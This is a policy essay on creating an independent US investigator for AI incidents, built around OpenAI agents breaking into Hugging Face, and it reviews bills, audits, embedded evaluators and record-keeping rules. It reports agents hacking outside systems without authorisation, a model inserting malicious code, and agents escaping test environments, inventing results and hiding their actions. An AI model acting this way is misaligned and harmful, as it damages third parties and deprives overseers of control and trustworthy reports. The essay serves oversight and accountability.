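Limiting the board to federal systems and critical infrastructure would leave out some important cases. Hugging Face is a private company, but the US government counts information technology among its critical infrastructure sectors, so the board could probably have investigated that incident. It would have had more trouble claiming jurisdiction over the Medicare break-in, where the victim was the Australian government, or Claude Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a programmer's project during the British test.

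The bill also focuses on hacking. An agent that faked the results of its developer's safety tests could be more dangerous than one that broke into a website, but it might not have hacked anything. Basing the trigger on the model's behaviour would make more sense, so that the board could investigate any serious case in which a model broke its developer's rules, whoever the victim was.

The board's planned staff also lean towards forensic expertise. Forensic experts can reconstruct what an agent did from server logs, as those at Hugging Face did, but explaining why it did so would also require people who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour.

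Markey's board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department helps American companies sell their products. This coordination is harmless if it means sharing facts, but it would be a serious weakness if it let the secretary influence which cases the board took or what it asked. The five-year terms may not protect the members either, because after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss them at will.

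### Bills that would stop, test or audit models

Other federal bills would give an investigator useful material without creating an investigator.

| Bill | Who would act | When | What an investigator could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board bill | A five-member board with its own staff | After a qualifying hack or near miss | Testimony under subpoena |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | When a model becomes too dangerous | Compulsory incident reports |
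| Secure AI Development Act | The National Security Agency and a new AI Risk Board | Mostly before a model's release | A government copy of the model; a voluntary incident database |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and the developers themselves | Through audits and transparency reports | A record of the developer's earlier practices |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The homeland security secretary could order developers to use that ability.

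Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Possible triggers include a model hiding its capabilities, evading a shutdown order or escaping control, and conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. These thresholds are much lower than California's. The Hugging Face incident could have qualified as a loss of control even though nobody was hurt.

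Developers would have to report incidents and could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating the law. OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 was about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 15% of that. California's law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. If the larger fine applied to late or incomplete reports, developers would have a far stronger reason to be frank than they do under California's law.

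The secretary would still need someone to establish the facts. Until OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, nobody could have told the secretary which model to shut down. A shutdown can also hinder an investigation. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype, so METR and Redwood Research could not rerun the test. A shutdown law should require the developer to keep a working copy that investigators can run in isolation.

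Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. The bill reached the Senate on July 21, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, so Warner presumably wrote it without knowing about OpenAI's part in the break-in. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's entry in the American Institute of Physics' legislation tracker, lists no co-sponsors.

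The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would have this board develop technical tests for dangerous capabilities and best practices for publishing information about models, protecting them from theft and managing the risk from employees. It does not list investigating incidents among the board's duties, although the board's name suggests that role.

The board's conflict rules would also need changing before it could investigate anyone. Its members would include outside experts, some from AI developers, and officials chosen by five federal agencies or departments. Members would have to disclose their financial ties publicly and stay out of decisions from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". An OpenAI employee could argue that a harsh finding about Anthropic would benefit OpenAI only indirectly. The old US cyber board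 had a clearer rule, which barred members from reviewing their employer's competitors.

Other parts of Warner's bill would help investigators more. At least 21 days before releasing a powerful model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, including its trained parameters and the software needed to run it. A government investigator could then test a released model without asking the developer for a copy. Under such a law, the NSA would have had GPT-5.6 Sol before the Hugging Face incident, but probably not the research prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype.

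The bill would also have NIST set up a system for companies, public bodies, campaign groups and researchers to voluntarily report confirmed or suspected incidents. Reports about the same event would share a single identifier, which could have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI realise sooner that they were looking at the same break-in, provided that both companies chose to file a report.

Warner's definition of a safety incident is broad enough to include near misses, since it covers any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. In most cases, California's law covers an incident only if someone has died or been injured.

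The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23, comes from a broader bill called the Great American AI Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it would bring in audits and transparency reports for the most advanced developers. An audit of OpenAI in the spring might have found that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during cybersecurity tests. Audits can also give investigators a description of the safeguards written before an accident, when the company had less reason to defend them. But an auditor who approved those safeguards would be a poor choice to investigate their failure.

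### The request for a federal inquiry

An independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not require a new law. In July, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open one with support from independent auditors.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the letter. Other signers included Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, David Kasten of Palisade Research, and J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, which later sued OpenAI and other developers. According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, the signers wanted investigators to determine how the break-in happened, whether the safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, and how to prevent a repeat. They also asked the White House to use the findings to design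 a clear process for assessing the risks of advanced AI.

These questions were broader than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood a few days later. The August investigation did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate or how to prevent a repeat.

The administration does not appear to have opened the inquiry. The closest it came to an answer was in September, when a White House official told Axios that the companies had the most expertise and needed to agree on what they wanted. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that companies that were worried about their models could slow them down (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

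The signers wanted someone other than OpenAI to establish what had happened. The official's point about expertise is fair, but it doesn't answer that request, because a company can have the expertise and still be unwilling to describe its managers' mistakes. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' openness was good but depended on "their goodwill", which he thought was not enough.

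Congress was still divided in December. At a House subcommittee hearing on December 2, Democrats signalled plans to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Subcommittee members also suggested that current law might be enough to deal with AI-driven cyberattacks (White, 2026, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

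Existing laws may well be enough to punish a company that deceives its customers or destroys evidence. But none of the investigations opened under those laws has to end in a public explanation of what caused the incident. The Republicans' argument is therefore stronger against new penalties than against a new investigator.

Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly once the new Congress began. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes one idea, a special Senate committee on AI. The Senate could create it by its own vote, without the House or the president, and could give it subpoena power, which makes it the fastest route to sworn testimony about the Hugging Face incident. But senators would run the inquiry in public while thinking about the next election, and they would rely on borrowed or newly hired staff for almost all of their technical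 knowledge. A committee could do useful work until a permanent body exists, especially if it published the documents it collected.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

While Congress debates, developers are making their own arrangements. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have continuing access similar to an employee's. That month, OpenAI offered a voluntary framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, after identifying six more incidents. Curi reported that more complex cases would involve third-party auditors.

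An embedded evaluator could avoid many of the problems that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, where the two groups spent much of their short time finding out what data existed. An evaluator who had worked there since the spring would already have known how OpenAI stored its transcripts and which teams received alerts, and might have heard about the message board in May. Embedded evaluators can also watch ordinary decisions, which helps when nobody records the important work, as the NTSB found at Boeing.

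The arrangement is weaker than Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors suggests. A bank cannot expel its supervisors, but a developer can end a voluntary agreement, limit the evaluator to certain teams or refuse particular records. Staff may also be wary of speaking to an evaluator whose contact at the company could lose their job, as METR's contact at OpenAI did.

Even legal access does not guarantee a warning. In its own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them. American bank supervisors normally keep their findings about individual banks confidential. That may prevent panic among depositors, but it would be a bad rule for AI incident investigations, because other developers and victims need the findings.

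METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report gives some idea of what inside access can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Jurkovic and colleagues, reviewing this conclusion for METR, thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

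They also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would therefore have overrated one of the company's main safeguards, even if every sentence in the report was true.

This is good evidence for letting evaluators see unredacted material and comment on it. Anthropic also deserves credit for leaving the criticism in. Readers still could not see the examples, so they had to rely on METR's judgment of how bad they were. The favourable conclusion also depended on the models' limited abilities, so it could stop being true as soon as Anthropic built a more capable one.

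Anthropic redacted much more of METR's later assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The two cases suggest that a developer may tolerate harsh criticism of its safety work more easily than the release of information that could help competitors. An incident investigation can involve both, since explaining why a model misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it.

Cotra gives several reasons for outside investigators to publish their evidence. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competing companies to share safety information privately, so they mostly learn about one another's methods from public documents. Publication also opens the work to scientists who would suffer from an AI disaster but have less to gain than company employees from building AI faster. When evaluators show their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which evaluators are too friendly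 to the companies.

Cotra admits that limited time and the need for redactions make complete openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, omitted the prompts its investigators gave the AI agents that searched the transcripts. Those prompts would have been worth publishing, because a badly worded question could easily have made the agents miss something.

### The records an investigator would need

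A standing investigator would have far more cases than it could study closely. In May 2026 METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

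METR proposes that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. If three people spent two months on each of the 44 incidents, the investigations would take 22 person-years. An agency with a few dozen investigators could manage this, but California has since counted more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. The NTSB handles the same problem by leaving all but a handful of its reports to staff.

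*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, proposes a way to sort the causes. The framework has three kinds of factor:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and its safeguards.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.
- Cognitive factors are mistakes the agent makes while working, such as misunderstanding a request.

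An incident can involve all three. Suppose someone emails a hospital a false order to clear its calendar. The hospital's scheduling agent mistakes the email for an instruction from the hospital's managers and cancels forty operations, and its training has rewarded it for acting quickly without checking. An investigator who found only the email would blame the sender, and the hospital would block that address, but the agent would still be ready to obey a false order from another address.

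Each part of that explanation requires different records. Ezell and colleagues group the useful information into logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. They recommend that developers and the businesses that use their agents keep this information and give it to investigators on request. In the hospital example, the activity log would contain the email and the agent's response. The documentation might show what training had rewarded, and the details of the scheduling tool would show whether it should have asked a human to confirm the cancellations.

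The framework is a useful checklist, but it suits some incidents better than others. At least one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and many worked together over several days, so they had not simply misunderstood what they were doing. Investigators also need to record how agents influence one another and what managers did about the warnings, which are hard to capture in an account of one agent's errors.

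Events in 2026 made it easier to judge how long developers should keep records. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare incident 54 days after it happened. If OpenAI had kept its internal records for only 30 days, it would have deleted the relevant transcripts before anyone knew to look for them. A year would be a sensible minimum for records of internal tests, and developers should have to keep all relevant records longer once an alert or complaint suggests an incident.

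Storage cost is a weak objection to such a rule. A token of English text is about four bytes, so 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take up roughly 5 gigabytes. A million such transcripts would fit on one large hard drive. Copies of the agents' working environments would need much more space, but a developer could keep those only for the most serious alerts.

Privacy is a weak objection to keeping transcripts of internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face incident, where the agents worked on artificial tasks. It is a much stronger objection when the transcripts contain customers' conversations. Lawmakers could therefore require developers to keep test transcripts for a long time and customers' data for a shorter time, with an exception when the developer detects a serious problem.

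Some evidence comes only from new experiments. According to The Decoder, METR thinks the most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of a model's training data and study how its behaviour changes. If an agent stopped attacking other companies after researchers removed a particular set of tasks, that would be much better evidence of the cause than anything the agent wrote about its motives. These tests can require repeating an expensive stage of training, so an investigator would need the authority to order them or enough computing power to run them.

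METR also wants investigators to ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A standing body could return six months later to check, much as the NTSB follows up on its recommendations.

### Secrets, scarce experts and national security

Developers have good reason to worry about giving their secrets to a new agency, because holding material from several competitors would make it an attractive target for spies. The theft of METR's API key showed that even an organisation full of AI specialists can neglect basic security. Warner's bill would require members of its board to obtain top-secret clearances, but a clearance mainly screens people and does not stop someone breaking into a badly protected server. Investigators could reduce the risk by studying the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, as long as the law prevented the developer from deciding when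 they had to leave.

Warner's bill would let the commerce secretary close a board meeting to the public if the meeting involved proprietary business information. That rule would be far too broad for an incident investigator, since almost everything about how a company trains a model is proprietary. The NTSB has a better rule, which lets the agency decide whether a key finding requires publishing such information.

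It would also be hard to find enough qualified investigators with no ties to the industry. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to judge their models.

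Some of the suggested alternatives look worse. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would have the skills and a strong incentive to find faults, but also an incentive to exaggerate them and copy what they saw. A former adviser to Trump suggested the programmer John Carmack, who has the ability, but one person could not get through the evidence from a case like Hugging Face. Contractors such as Booz Allen have more staff and already evaluate AI for clients, but they may hope to win work from the companies they would investigate.

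A permanent agency could hire people from the industry, require them to sell their shares, and keep them away from cases involving recent employers. It could borrow a developer's engineers, under rules like the NTSB's, when it lacked the necessary knowledge. The agency would still have to compete with developers for staff. Government salaries will rarely match what developers pay, though some researchers already accept less to work at nonprofits and public institutes.

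Critics might also expect a government board to be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Appointing members could be slow. After the White House fired Alvin Brown from the NTSB, the Senate took nine months to confirm a replacement. But a permanent staff could start work on the day of an incident, whereas METR first had to negotiate access. METR suggests that narrower early investigations could give the public the basic facts while a full inquiry continues. The final report may describe a model the company has already retired, but a fault in how the company trains or supervises its models could also affect the next one.

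The national security objection is harder to answer, because governments have legitimate reasons to keep some hacking methods secret and may want to protect the companies that supply their technology. Under Warner's bill, the director of the NSA would select at least one board member, and the NSA would test the models before release. If an incident involved a model the NSA had tested, that member should not take part in the investigation. The board could put details of an attack in a classified annex, but it should still publish who knew about the danger and what they did.

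Secrecy also creates problems abroad, where governments have become uneasy about how much control the US government has over the American models they use. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch", according to a Reuters report cited by Politico. An American investigator that kept its evidence from an affected country would add to that unease. In the Medicare case, the victim was in Australia, while the developer's staff and records were mostly in the United States.

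When a plane crashes, the country where it was built can send a representative to the investigation. The representative has access to the evidence and can bring advisers from the manufacturer. This is one reason the NTSB works on so many foreign cases. An American AI investigator could join Australian investigations in the same way, and use its subpoena power to get records and testimony that an Australian board could not easily obtain.
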